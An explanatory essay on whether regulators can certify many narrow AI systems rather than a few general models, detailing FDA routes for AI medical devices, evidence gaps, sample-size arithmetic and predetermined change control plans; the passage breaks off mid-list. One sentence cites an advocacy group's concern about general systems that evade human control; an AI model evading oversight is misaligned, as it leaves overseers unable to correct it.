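# Certifying many specialised AI systems instead of a few general ones

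## Many specialised AI systems or a few general ones

Certification is a decision by a regulator, or a body it has authorised, that a product meets set requirements. Among AI products, regulators have the most practice certifying medical software. US regulators have cleared more than a thousand single-purpose AI products, such as software that finds strokes on brain scans.

Some researchers expect much of AI to develop into a large number of domain systems, each built or adapted for one field or task. Others expect a few general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task without retraining, to take over most of the work. A hospital with a hundred jobs for AI, from reading chest X-rays to drafting discharge letters, could buy one model for all of them or a separate system for each. An assessor would then have to check either one very broad system or a hundred narrow ones, each with its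 own maker, updates and ways of going wrong. The questions are whether the narrow systems would be safer and whether anyone could keep up with checking them.

Medical regulators check and approve a product only for its intended use, meaning a specific purpose, set of users and group of patients. If a regulator approves software that helps radiologists find strokes on adults' brain scans, the approval does not cover children, tumours, or use by a nurse working without a radiologist. Premarket review means examining a product before its maker may sell it, and postmarket surveillance means collecting evidence about the product in use and acting on that evidence. Surveillance matters because performance can drift, or shift over time, as patients, scanners or hospital practice change, even when the software stays the same. The software often changes too, and a new version may need another review.

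An assessor can plan much of the assessment from a system's intended use, including which patients to test on and what counts as a right answer. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use to base these decisions on.

### Why AI might specialise

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was an early and very long statement of the idea. In it, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for earlier work on nanotechnology, proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. The collection as a whole would be general, but no single service would have to be. Much earlier writing on AI risk had instead pictured a superintelligent system as a single agent that pursues goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better.

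Translation is the standard example. A translation system translates a text and then stops. It may draw on a wide knowledge of psychology, history or engineering to do this well, but its task is still narrow. It also does not need to contain the machinery that trained it, so developers can spend heavily on building and testing it and then release a stable product. Drexler writes that such products "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation". On this account, a model that knows a great deal about everything could still be a translation service if it only translates.

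In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for narrower systems because resources are limited. A developer has finite energy to spend on training, and if it is spread over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at them. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), according to which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. An algorithm does well on one class of problems because its assumptions fit that class. Another reason they give is negative transfer: when one network learns several tasks together, the tasks can compete for its capacity or pull its settings in opposite directions, which hurts performance. AlphaFold, which predicts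 the structure of proteins, made its great gains with a design and a training procedure meant for that one problem. They expect that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse at either task than a specialist.

This is a good argument against a system that can do everything, but nobody is trying to certify one. The hospital has only a hundred tasks, and they have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that when tasks share a structure, training on one can help a system with another. They also accept that a large model may specialise internally by routing each query to a subset of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A regulator would still see such a model as one product. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have a different objection, which is that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They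 say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that no brain ever has enough of these, and that real brains can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge an AI by how fast it learns new tasks, because the list of skills one might test is endless. But a patient depends on how well the system does its task, however quickly it learned to do so, so certifiers still have to test that skill.

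Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, citing energy costs and the poor quality of web text. They propose small language models, each trained on curated material from one field and paired with an explicit map of its concepts, such as a knowledge graph, which records facts and the relations between them. An orchestrator, itself a small general-purpose model, splits each query into parts and assigns them to the specialised models. Asked to evaluate a new drug, it might send one part to a legal model and another to a biochemistry model, which then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues call such a collection a "society" and expect it to allow "easier validation" than one giant model. This is plausible for the individual models, since an assessor can test a biochemistry model on biochemistry. However, someone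 must also test the splitting, the routing and the reconciling. The society as a whole may also change often, because an organisation can swap in an updated model without retraining the rest, which is one of the design's attractions.

### General and medical models compared

So far the leading developers have favoured general systems over specialised ones, and the strongest public models at the end of 2026 are all general-purpose. Researchers in medicine have repeatedly tested whether general models also outperform specialised ones within that field.

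*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 language models, six of them medical, on 30 medical benchmarks that range from exam questions to calculations and open-ended clinical reasoning. On tasks with definite right or wrong answers, general models took the first seven places. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth, with a win rate (a weighted measure of how a model fares against the others) of 0.60, against 0.66 for the leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On open-ended tasks, which other language models graded, Baichuan-M3 came third behind two versions of GPT-5. The fairly small Baichuan-M2 also beat some much larger general models. Both sides of the debate can cite these results, since medically tuned models did better than their general counterparts but still trailed the best general models.

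The models in *Medmarks* are now several generations old, and a newer result is more favourable to specialised models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team at the South Korean internet company NAVER further trained Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, on medical tasks. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations marked against written criteria, rose from 23.8 to 51.5 with extended reasoning switched on. This was higher than the score of any proprietary model in the comparison, though the scores aren't corrected for length, which may favour long answers. On a companion test, HealthBench Professional, the team claims a lead only over other open models. KMed is also an awkward example of a system of many narrow models, because the team trained a separate specialist for each kind of medical task but then merged them so that it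 could deploy a single model.

Smaller comparisons have mixed results. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they had not seen before. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the medical models, and neither version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat the ordinary Gemma 3. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a benchmark of complex clinical cases, medical models got 64.1% of final diagnoses right in cardiology and respiratory medicine, against 60.0% for proprietary general models, but the proprietary models performed more consistently across eight specialties. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to real questions from the point of care and ranked the specialised tool OpenEvidence first.

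*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that nearly all the medical models it tested failed to beat several general ones. It cautions that the two groups also differed in generation, training scale and overall ability, so the result does not show that medical training is useless. The same caution applies to most of the results above.

Accuracy may not settle whether specialised or general systems prevail. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on MedGemma, reports that the rival that needed the most computation used 500 times as much as the version of MedGemma with 4 billion parameters. NAVER's team built KMed for institutions that have modest hardware and are not allowed to send patient data off-site. A hospital can therefore have good reasons to run a small medical model even where a large general one would give better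 answers. The future will probably be a mixture of the two, but nobody can yet state the proportions with much confidence.

### Three kinds of split

Developers can make a hundred systems in quite different ways, and how they make them determines how much of the evidence for one system an assessor can reuse for the next.

Developers can train each system from scratch on its own data. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It learned only from 60,000 computed solutions to one type of engineering problem, the bending of loaded shafts. Two systems trained this way share no parameters and perhaps no data. An assessor can reuse test methods, and can check once whether a company's procedures are careful, but good results for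 one system are little evidence about another. The advantage is that the systems are fairly independent, so finding a flaw in one gives no particular reason to expect it in the others.

The developers of KMed and MedGemma instead started from a base model, a model on which others build their own products, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on more specialised material. Some facts about the base model hold for every product that contains it: where the training data came from, how its maker controls new versions, and which faults people have already found. An assessor could examine these once. One possible way to do this is through a "master file", a confidential dossier on a component that other companies may cite, with permission, in their applications to the US Food and Drug Administration.

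Performance is different, because fine-tuning can lower it as well as raise it. NAVER's team cites an earlier project in which further training raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, from 22.4 to 17.6. Anyone relying on the old MedXpertQA result would have overestimated the new model. Products built on the same base model may also share faults, so a hundred separate approvals could all miss the same one.

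A company can also leave the model unchanged and configure it for each use, with different instructions, reference documents, tools and limits on access. The hundred systems then contain the same model, so the most evidence carries over from one to another. However, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) stresses that prompting and other downstream choices can make one model behave very differently on tasks that look alike. When the maker replaces the model, every use of it changes at once.

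Researchers draw the line between these arrangements in different places. Leitão Filho and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a weaker degree of the specialisation they got by training from scratch, while Wang and colleagues still count a fine-tuned general model as general. For an assessor, the label matters less than knowing which parts have changed since the last test.

### Are bounded systems safer?

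Bounded tasks are easier to test. This is the less contested half of the safety argument, and Wang and colleagues explain it well. A developer who trains a system to predict one outcome can hold back some data with known answers and count how often the system gets them right. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test. A general-purpose language model is trained to predict missing words, but people want to use it for other tasks. Evaluators therefore test broad capabilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice questions, and a good score is only weak evidence that the model will do a particular job well in a particular hospital.

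Leitão Filho and colleagues turn the case for bounded systems into a sum. The expected harm from using a model is

E[H] = Σ P(d) × ε(d) × H(d)

added up over all domains d, where P(d) is the probability that a query belongs to the domain, ε(d) is the model's error rate there and H(d) is the harm that an error does. If a system makes almost no errors inside its domain and refuses every query from outside, all the terms come out at or near zero.

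Both conditions are hard to meet. When Leitão Filho and colleagues asked Mini-Enedina about history and literature, it produced repetitive, incoherent text instead of refusing. They consider this a tolerable failure because the user sees at once that something is wrong, whereas a general model may give a fluent but false answer. But a stroke detector that always returns "stroke" or "no stroke" would give no such warning if given the wrong kind of scan. They also admit that the edges of a domain are often fuzzy. They did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same 60,000 solutions, so the benefit of narrow training itself remains unmeasured.

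The harder dispute is over what happens when people combine bounded systems. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Richard Ngo, 2019) replies to Drexler that it is hard to be sure each service is safe if each is powerful, but that a combination of weak services will struggle to compete with a unified system. Many tasks are hard to divide. To write the essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, and it is not obvious how several services would share that work. A further service that learned to combine the others for any given task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out plans over long periods. It would then look rather like the general agent that Drexler hoped to do without, equipped with a set of capable tools.

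The orchestrator that Belova and colleagues propose is in this position. As described, it is a lightweight router, and Ngo's worry would not apply to it. The worry would apply if competition led operators to give the router more and more of the planning. Drexler also acknowledged that AI services carry risks. His 2019 report has a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and the risks it covers include help for bad actors and for the builders of dangerous agents.

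The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that Drexler and his critics disagree mostly about how large the efficient pieces, or "lumps", of AI services will be. Both sides agree that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than what happens inside them. The critics expect large lumps, partly because machine learning systems trained end to end have tended to beat those assembled from parts. Hanson is doubtful, and recalls that Marx and Engels predicted huge firms in every industry, which most scholars today do not expect. The analogy is loose, but the size of the lumps matters a good deal for certification because it determines how many systems there are to assess and how much happens inside each one, out of the assessor's sight.

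### Regulating the model or the use

Lawmakers can regulate a model or its uses. Wang and colleagues favour regulating uses. They argue that all uses of a general model share only technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but reveal little about harm, because the same model may write children's stories in one place and screen job applicants in another. They would allow rules based on technical properties only if rules for uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

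The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, regards this approach as out of date because it suited a time when almost every AI system was narrow. The group argues that general models bring dangers no single sector's regulator is equipped to handle: misuse across many fields, very rapid progress, and systems that evade human control. It wants a central regulator that sets stricter requirements for more capable models. Anton Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects to treating AI as a product. Leicht argues that product rules address harms in one field at a time and cannot weigh them against benefits elsewhere. They also miss effects that build up over many products. Whatever smartphones have done to teenagers, for example, no single phone or app could account for it. Nor do product rules cover models that a developer runs only in-house. Leicht would instead direct policy at developers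 and at inputs such as computing power, and accepts that this would allow some preventable harm.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government can assess both whether a model could help a criminal and whether it reads brain scans correctly. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, with separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Leicht considers this layering of rules a burden. For certifying medical products, though, rules about developers and computing power do not establish whether a particular system works on a hospital's patients, which is what the hospital needs to know.

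The choice of which systems to regulate also affects what developers build. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that a law requiring more oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to create more specialised ones. In his view, most applications in business, science and medicine call for a specialised system anyway, and a general model narrowed to a few questions becomes "much more innocuous". The incentive could easily reverse if the law burdens specialised systems more. For example, if every medical system needs its own approval, but a general chatbot whose maker declares no medical purpose needs none, developers have a reason to keep their systems general.

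### Counting the work

The bill for certifying many systems has a simple form:

total work = number of systems × (first approval + changes + monitoring)

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a regulator oversees a hundred systems. A first approval takes an assessor ten weeks, each system changes twice a year at two weeks per change, and monitoring takes three weeks a year. Over five years, one system needs 10 + 5 × (4 + 3) = 45 weeks of work, and the hundred need 4,500. First approvals account for only 1,000 of these weeks, so a regulator that hired only for new applications would have staff for less than a quarter of the work.

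Suppose all hundred systems rest on one base model and change only when it does. Suppose also that an assessor can do six of the ten approval weeks, and one of the two weeks for each change, once for all of them. The total is then about 2,900 weeks, roughly a third less than without sharing. Monitoring takes as long as before, because drift depends on each site's patients and equipment. Sharing the work this way would save almost no time if the systems were trained separately. It might save more than a third if they were a single model configured a hundred times, provided the configurations are simple enough for the shared evidence to apply to each.

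If regulators approve AI systems by intended use, one general model with a hundred medical uses may need a hundred evaluations, because, as Wang and colleagues argue, the harms appear only in the combination of a model and its setting. The "number of systems" in the formula then becomes the number of uses, and a hospital that buys one general model could face nearly as many tests as a hospital that buys a hundred specialised ones.

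The formula also leaves out some work. A doctor can ask the general model to do a task outside the hundred that were evaluated, and the model will probably attempt it. This is less of a risk with a hundred separate systems, but once a hospital lets them pass work to one another, someone has to check the combinations, and there are 4,950 pairs alone.

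## How US regulators cleared more than a thousand single-purpose AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI one product at a time, so its records can be used to measure the work of certifying many systems. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). In US law, a "device" can be a computer program.

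### The three routes to market

A company's route to market depends on how risky its device is and whether something similar is already on sale. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from class I (least risky) to class III (most risky).

Most AI devices fall into class II and take the 510(k) route. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market, but it usually doesn't need to run a new clinical trial.

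De Novo review is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The company has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA agrees, later applicants can use the device as their predicate. The FDA can also set "special controls", such as tests, that both the device and later ones of the same type must meet.

Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to class III devices. The company must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials. PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears, took this route in 1995 and is the earliest device on the FDA's list of AI devices.

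The table compares the three routes. The standard fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027; small businesses that qualify pay a quarter as much. The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) and are based on the 952 AI devices on the list in November 2024, only four of which had come through premarket approval. The device counts are Mesko's.

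| Route | What the company must show | Standard fee | AI devices, September 2026 | Median review time for AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | $28,653 | 1,553 | 134 days |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of device | $191,020 | 40 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device, with clinical evidence | $636,732 | 21 | 349 days |

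### A 510(k) from start to finish

A fairly typical product, invented here as an example, looks for signs of stroke on CT scans of adults' heads and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list.

The company first writes a statement of intended use. In it, the company specifies the type of scan, the patients and the users, and explains that the software only changes the order of the list, so a radiologist still reads every scan. Real statements are often vaguer. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 565 of 948 statements gave no patient ages, and that only 42 devices had labels specifically covering patients under 18. If a statement leaves out age, an assessor can't tell from it whether the test set should include children.

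Next the company picks a predicate, probably an earlier product that also flags strokes. The two products must have the same intended use. Their technological characteristics must also be the same, or differ only in ways that "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness", in FDA wording quoted by *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A product with a different neural network could well pass this test. But if the new product also recommended a treatment, its intended use would no longer match, and the company would need another predicate or a De Novo review.

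The company then tests the software on scans that it did not use for training. Experts label the scans, and the company calculates the software's sensitivity (the share of strokes it flags) and specificity (the share of stroke-free scans it does not flag). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a median sample size of 300 among the devices whose public summaries gave one. Suppose the invented product has 300 test scans, half of them showing strokes, and flags 138 of the 150 strokes. Its measured sensitivity is 92%, but with so few strokes the true figure could plausibly be from about 87% to 95%. If the predicate had a sensitivity of 90%, the new product may be slightly better or slightly worse.

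Finally, the company pays the fee and applies. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) sets out the timetable. Staff first check that the application is complete, normally within 15 days. They should raise any substantive problems, such as a lack of scans from older machines, by day 60 and decide by day 90. The FDA aims to meet both the 60-day and the 90-day deadline for 95% of applications. The time the company spends preparing its answers doesn't count, so the wait is often much longer than 90 days.

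In the office that reviews neurological and physical medicine devices, most of which contain no AI, the average 510(k) from fiscal year 2024 spent 79 days with the FDA and another 77 with the company. Of the 300 applications from that year that the office accepted for review, it cleared 247 and refused 21. Companies withdrew 10, and the FDA closed nearly all the others without a decision. Outright refusal is uncommon, but reviewers' questions may lead a company to improve its evidence or give up.

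The FDA also lets accredited private organisations carry out the main review of some 510(k)s, but they have handled only about 3% of the applications for AI devices, according to IntuitionLabs.

If the FDA clears the stroke product, the clearance covers the version it reviewed. A significant later change may need another 510(k), unless a change control plan approved with the device allows it.

### What the 1,614 devices are

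Radiology accounts for 1,230 (76%) of the devices on the list, followed by cardiovascular medicine (154), neurology (76), anaesthesiology (30), gastroenterology–urology (27) and haematology (22). Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, attribute radiology's lead to its early move to digital images, large sets of labelled scans, well-defined tasks, and scanner makers that could add AI to machines they already sold. Radiology's share of authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

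The list is a rough guide to the number of certified systems. Lee and Youn explain that each entry is one authorisation, so an updated version of a product with its own application counts again. The list also has gaps, and the FDA does not present it as exhaustive. The agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and hospitals use some predictive software that never goes through FDA review. Some entries are physical devices with AI software in them. RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals, reported on a study of 903 listed devices in which 664 were purely software and the rest were physical devices of this kind.

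Nearly all of the FDA's experience is with narrow systems. Mesko reports that no device authorised by September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model. However, IntuitionLabs describes a triage product from Aidoc, cleared in 2026, that is built on a base model. The FDA has therefore begun to clear products built on shared models, but its record so far provides little evidence about general-purpose systems.

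The number of companies also matters, because an assessor who knows one product from a careful company has less to learn when assessing its next one. Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 372 companies with devices listed by 2024, of which 228 had only one. The six companies with the most devices had between 21 and 68 each, and together accounted for about a quarter of the total.

### Whether reviewers kept up

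By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 6 AI devices in 2015, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. AI devices were still only roughly a tenth of all new devices authorised through the three routes in 2025. That total was about 3,300, the sum of figures in *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*, an analysis by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

Review times have not risen much despite the extra workload. The median 510(k) review for an AI device took 134 days in the records up to 2024, and IntuitionLabs puts the 2025 median at 142. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that individual reviews took from 7 to 722 days. For devices of all kinds, MedTech Dive (2026) reports an average of about 156 days in the first half of 2026, seven or eight days more than before. Premarket approvals slowed far more, from an average of 402 days to 599, though a few outliers explain much of the rise.

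The FDA missed its goal for the total time to decide on 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Its draft agreement with industry would lower the goal from 128 days to 112 over 2028–2032, MedTech Dive reports.

But reviewers can meet deadlines by checking less. In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Zuckerman told the agency that it has too few subject experts, so lead reviewers must judge software, cybersecurity and electrical safety even where they lack the expertise. To meet their deadlines, she said, many assume that a device meets criteria they could not evaluate. She is only one critic, and she gave no count of such reviews. Still, the figures do have a gap, because the agreed goals measure speed and include no comparable measure of quality.

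Fees look like less of an obstacle to certifying many systems. A company with a hundred domain systems would pay about $2.9 million in standard fees to submit them all through the 510(k) route, or $19 million if every one needed a De Novo review. The evidence is likely to cost more, at least if the company gathers it properly.

### The evidence behind the clearances

Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's public decision summaries for all 691 AI devices on its list authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. They checked whether each summary described the study, its results, and any safety problems, and found that many left out basic facts. They then matched the devices with the FDA's adverse event and recall databases as of November 2024.

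| What the summary reported | Devices (of 691) |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 (28.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Assessment of bias between patient groups | 60 (8.7%) |
| Possible risks to health | 42 (6.1%) |
| Demographic make-up of the test group | 31 (4.5%) |
| Patient outcomes | 3 (0.4%) |

Only six summaries cited a randomised trial. The share of devices with a reported bias assessment rose from 2.5% among those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% among those cleared in or after 2021. Over the same period, the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, even as the number of devices grew faster.

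In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) asked whether the AI devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 make patients healthier. They used a program to search the medical literature for device names together with outcomes such as death or readmission. They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and looked for publications linked to those trials. They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Only three trials had a patient-centred outcome, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life, as their main measure. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy, and three-quarters had 500 participants or fewer.

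The title is stronger than this method can support. The search could easily miss a trial whose number isn't on the FDA's page, or a study that uses a different product name. The paper's count of just 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications includes only publications linked to the registered trials. Lin and colleagues searched by device and company name and found related peer-reviewed research for 272 of their 691 devices. Much of that research probably tested accuracy, so it doesn't overturn the main finding that evidence of benefit to patients is very rare.

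Other estimates are less bleak because they accept more kinds of evidence. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that about 43% of devices had no clinical validation data and 28% had been tested prospectively, meaning on patients enrolled for the purpose. A test on stored scans can show that the invented stroke product recognises strokes, but finding out whether patients get treatment sooner and recover better requires studying the hospital with and without the product.

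### How predicates pass on a gap

A 510(k) applicant compares its device with a predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. If nobody tested the first device for its effect on patients, every later device can pass an accuracy comparison without anyone testing its effect either. Lin and colleagues warn that small risks can also accumulate over generations of devices. They cite a finding that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices without AI. The evidence for those older devices may reveal little about how a learned model fails.

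Accuracy can also decline from one device to the next. Suppose the first stroke detector finds 90% of strokes, and reviewers accept each successor if it is no more than two percentage points worse than its predicate. The fifth successor could then find only 80%, even though every device passed its comparison. If each test included 150 strokes, the uncertainty would exceed two points, so the tests could not reliably detect any single drop.

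Reviewers can prevent this by holding every device to a fixed standard as well as to its predicate. The special controls from a De Novo decision can serve as that standard if they set a minimum level of performance, but they are much less useful if they only require a certain type of test.

### The case for the current system

Most of these devices are moderate-risk aids to a clinician, so it would be odd to require the same evidence for them as for a new heart valve. The invented stroke product, for example, does not decide treatment on its own. If it misses a stroke, the scan stays in the ordinary queue and a radiologist reads it later. The patient may still lose valuable time, and a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at scans it did not flag.

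The public summaries also omit most of the information in the applications the FDA reviewed, according to Carey in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reports the agency's statement that every listed device has had "a focused review" of its overall safety and effectiveness. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can see only the public evidence and has to trust the rest.

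Defenders can also point to the small number of known problems. Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%), covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 40 devices (5.8%), some of them several times. Quite possibly, the rates are low because the devices are safe.

The same rates could also mean that few people notice or report failures. When software misses a stroke, the case can look like an ordinary delay in diagnosis, and the doctor may never learn of the software's error. Lin and colleagues found adverse events for 2.0% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 7.1% of older ones, but the newer devices had also had less time to fail.

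Many of the recalls also involved faults that had little to do with AI, such as scanner noise that could damage hearing and grease that left marks on images. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. Even the basic rate is uncertain, since Zapotoczny and colleagues list recalls for 14.3% of their 952 devices. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing how often hospitals used each device and how often someone checked its results, which recall counts don't show.

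### How many cases a proof takes

An assessor who wants firm evidence of safety before approval needs a lot of cases. Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and that the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases with no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

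When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If a device has no failures in 300 cases, the median sample size in the summaries, an assessor can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 1%. An assessor would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 if one case fails.

Only scans that show a stroke can be used to measure how often the software misses one. If one scan in twenty shows a stroke, a hospital must collect some 60,000 routine scans to get 3,000 strokes, unless it can search its archive for them. Ten scans of the same patient, or thousands from one type of scanner, provide less information than the formula assumes.

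Imaging software generally makes errors far more often than once in a thousand cases. The invented product, for example, misses 8% of strokes. For such products, a limit of 1 in 1,000 makes more sense for serious errors that the radiologist also misses. But then the test has to include radiologists at work, which makes each case more expensive.

A thousand systems that share no evidence need about 3,000 clean cases each, or three million in total. Even then, if every system had a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 would pass by luck and could reach the market. To be 95% sure that none passes, an assessor would need about 9,900 clean cases for each system, or nearly ten million in all.

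A total of 3,000 cases is too few to check a general model in each of a thousand distinct uses. If the assessor spreads the cases evenly and the model passes them all, the result shows that its average failure rate over that mix of uses is below 1 in 1,000. But each use gets only three cases, and a model that fails half the time in one use has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three.

The saving depends on how much evidence carries over from one use to another. Let c be the share of the evidence for each use that a common set of tests can supply. The total is then

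cases = 3,000 × c + 1,000 × 3,000 × (1 − c)

If nothing carries over, the general model needs three million cases, as many as the separate systems. If half carries over, it needs about 1.5 million, and if nine-tenths does, about 303,000. The same formula applies to a thousand domain systems built on one base model, so a general model needs fewer cases only if its c, the fraction that carries over, is higher than theirs.

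An assessor can't assume c is high just because the uses share parameters, since fine-tuning and prompts can both change how well a model does a task. To estimate c, someone has to test a good sample of the uses separately and see whether results on some predict results on the rest. Results on chest X-rays from one make of scanner might predict results on those from another fairly well. Between chest X-rays and discharge letters, c is probably close to zero for the errors that matter most, because a model's record of spotting tumours is very weak evidence of whether it will copy a drug dose correctly.

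## Approving future changes in advance: the predetermined change control plan

Suppose the company behind the invented stroke product wants to retrain its model on new scans every three months. A device cleared through the 510(k) route needs a new application if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could. Four applications a year would cost about $115,000 in standard fees. At the median review time of 134 days, the company would finish each new version about six weeks before the FDA cleared the previous one.

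The company could keep its software locked, so that the same input always gives the same output until it issues a new version. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) points out that device rules have typically covered locked algorithms. An adaptive algorithm, which changes after release, is harder to regulate because its outputs may later differ from those the regulator saw. But the performance of locked software can also drift, and slow approvals keep the outdated version in use for longer.

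In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make those changes without a new application.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. In February 2020 it authorised one of the first devices with such a plan, Caption Guidance, which helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over the plans in December 2022, as RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* explains. The provision is now section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

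Under section 515C, a company doesn't need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The FDA can set performance requirements for the changed device, require certain labelling, and require the company to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Companies can also include a plan in a De Novo request.

Other regulators took up the idea. In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator jointly published five principles for these plans: they should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and written with the device's whole life cycle in mind. The EU's AI Act has its own rule on changes planned in advance.

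The details are in FDA guidance, which, unlike the statute, does not bind companies. The FDA issued a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device* (2024) describes the two versions as largely consistent.

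The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 text had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The recommendations themselves seem to have changed little, if at all. The summary in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) both describe the same three-part plan.

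### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the company intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. The stroke company might list retraining on new scans to raise sensitivity and accepting images from two more makes of CT scanner. It would also state how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will be manual or automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that a company can test, so a general promise to keep improving the model would not be enough.

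The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The company explains how it will collect new scans and who will decide whether each one shows a stroke. It must keep the test scans away from the developers, and they should generally come from different hospitals than the training scans.
- **Retraining.** The company identifies the parts of the software that may change and the events that will start a retraining, such as a certain number of new scans or signs of drift.
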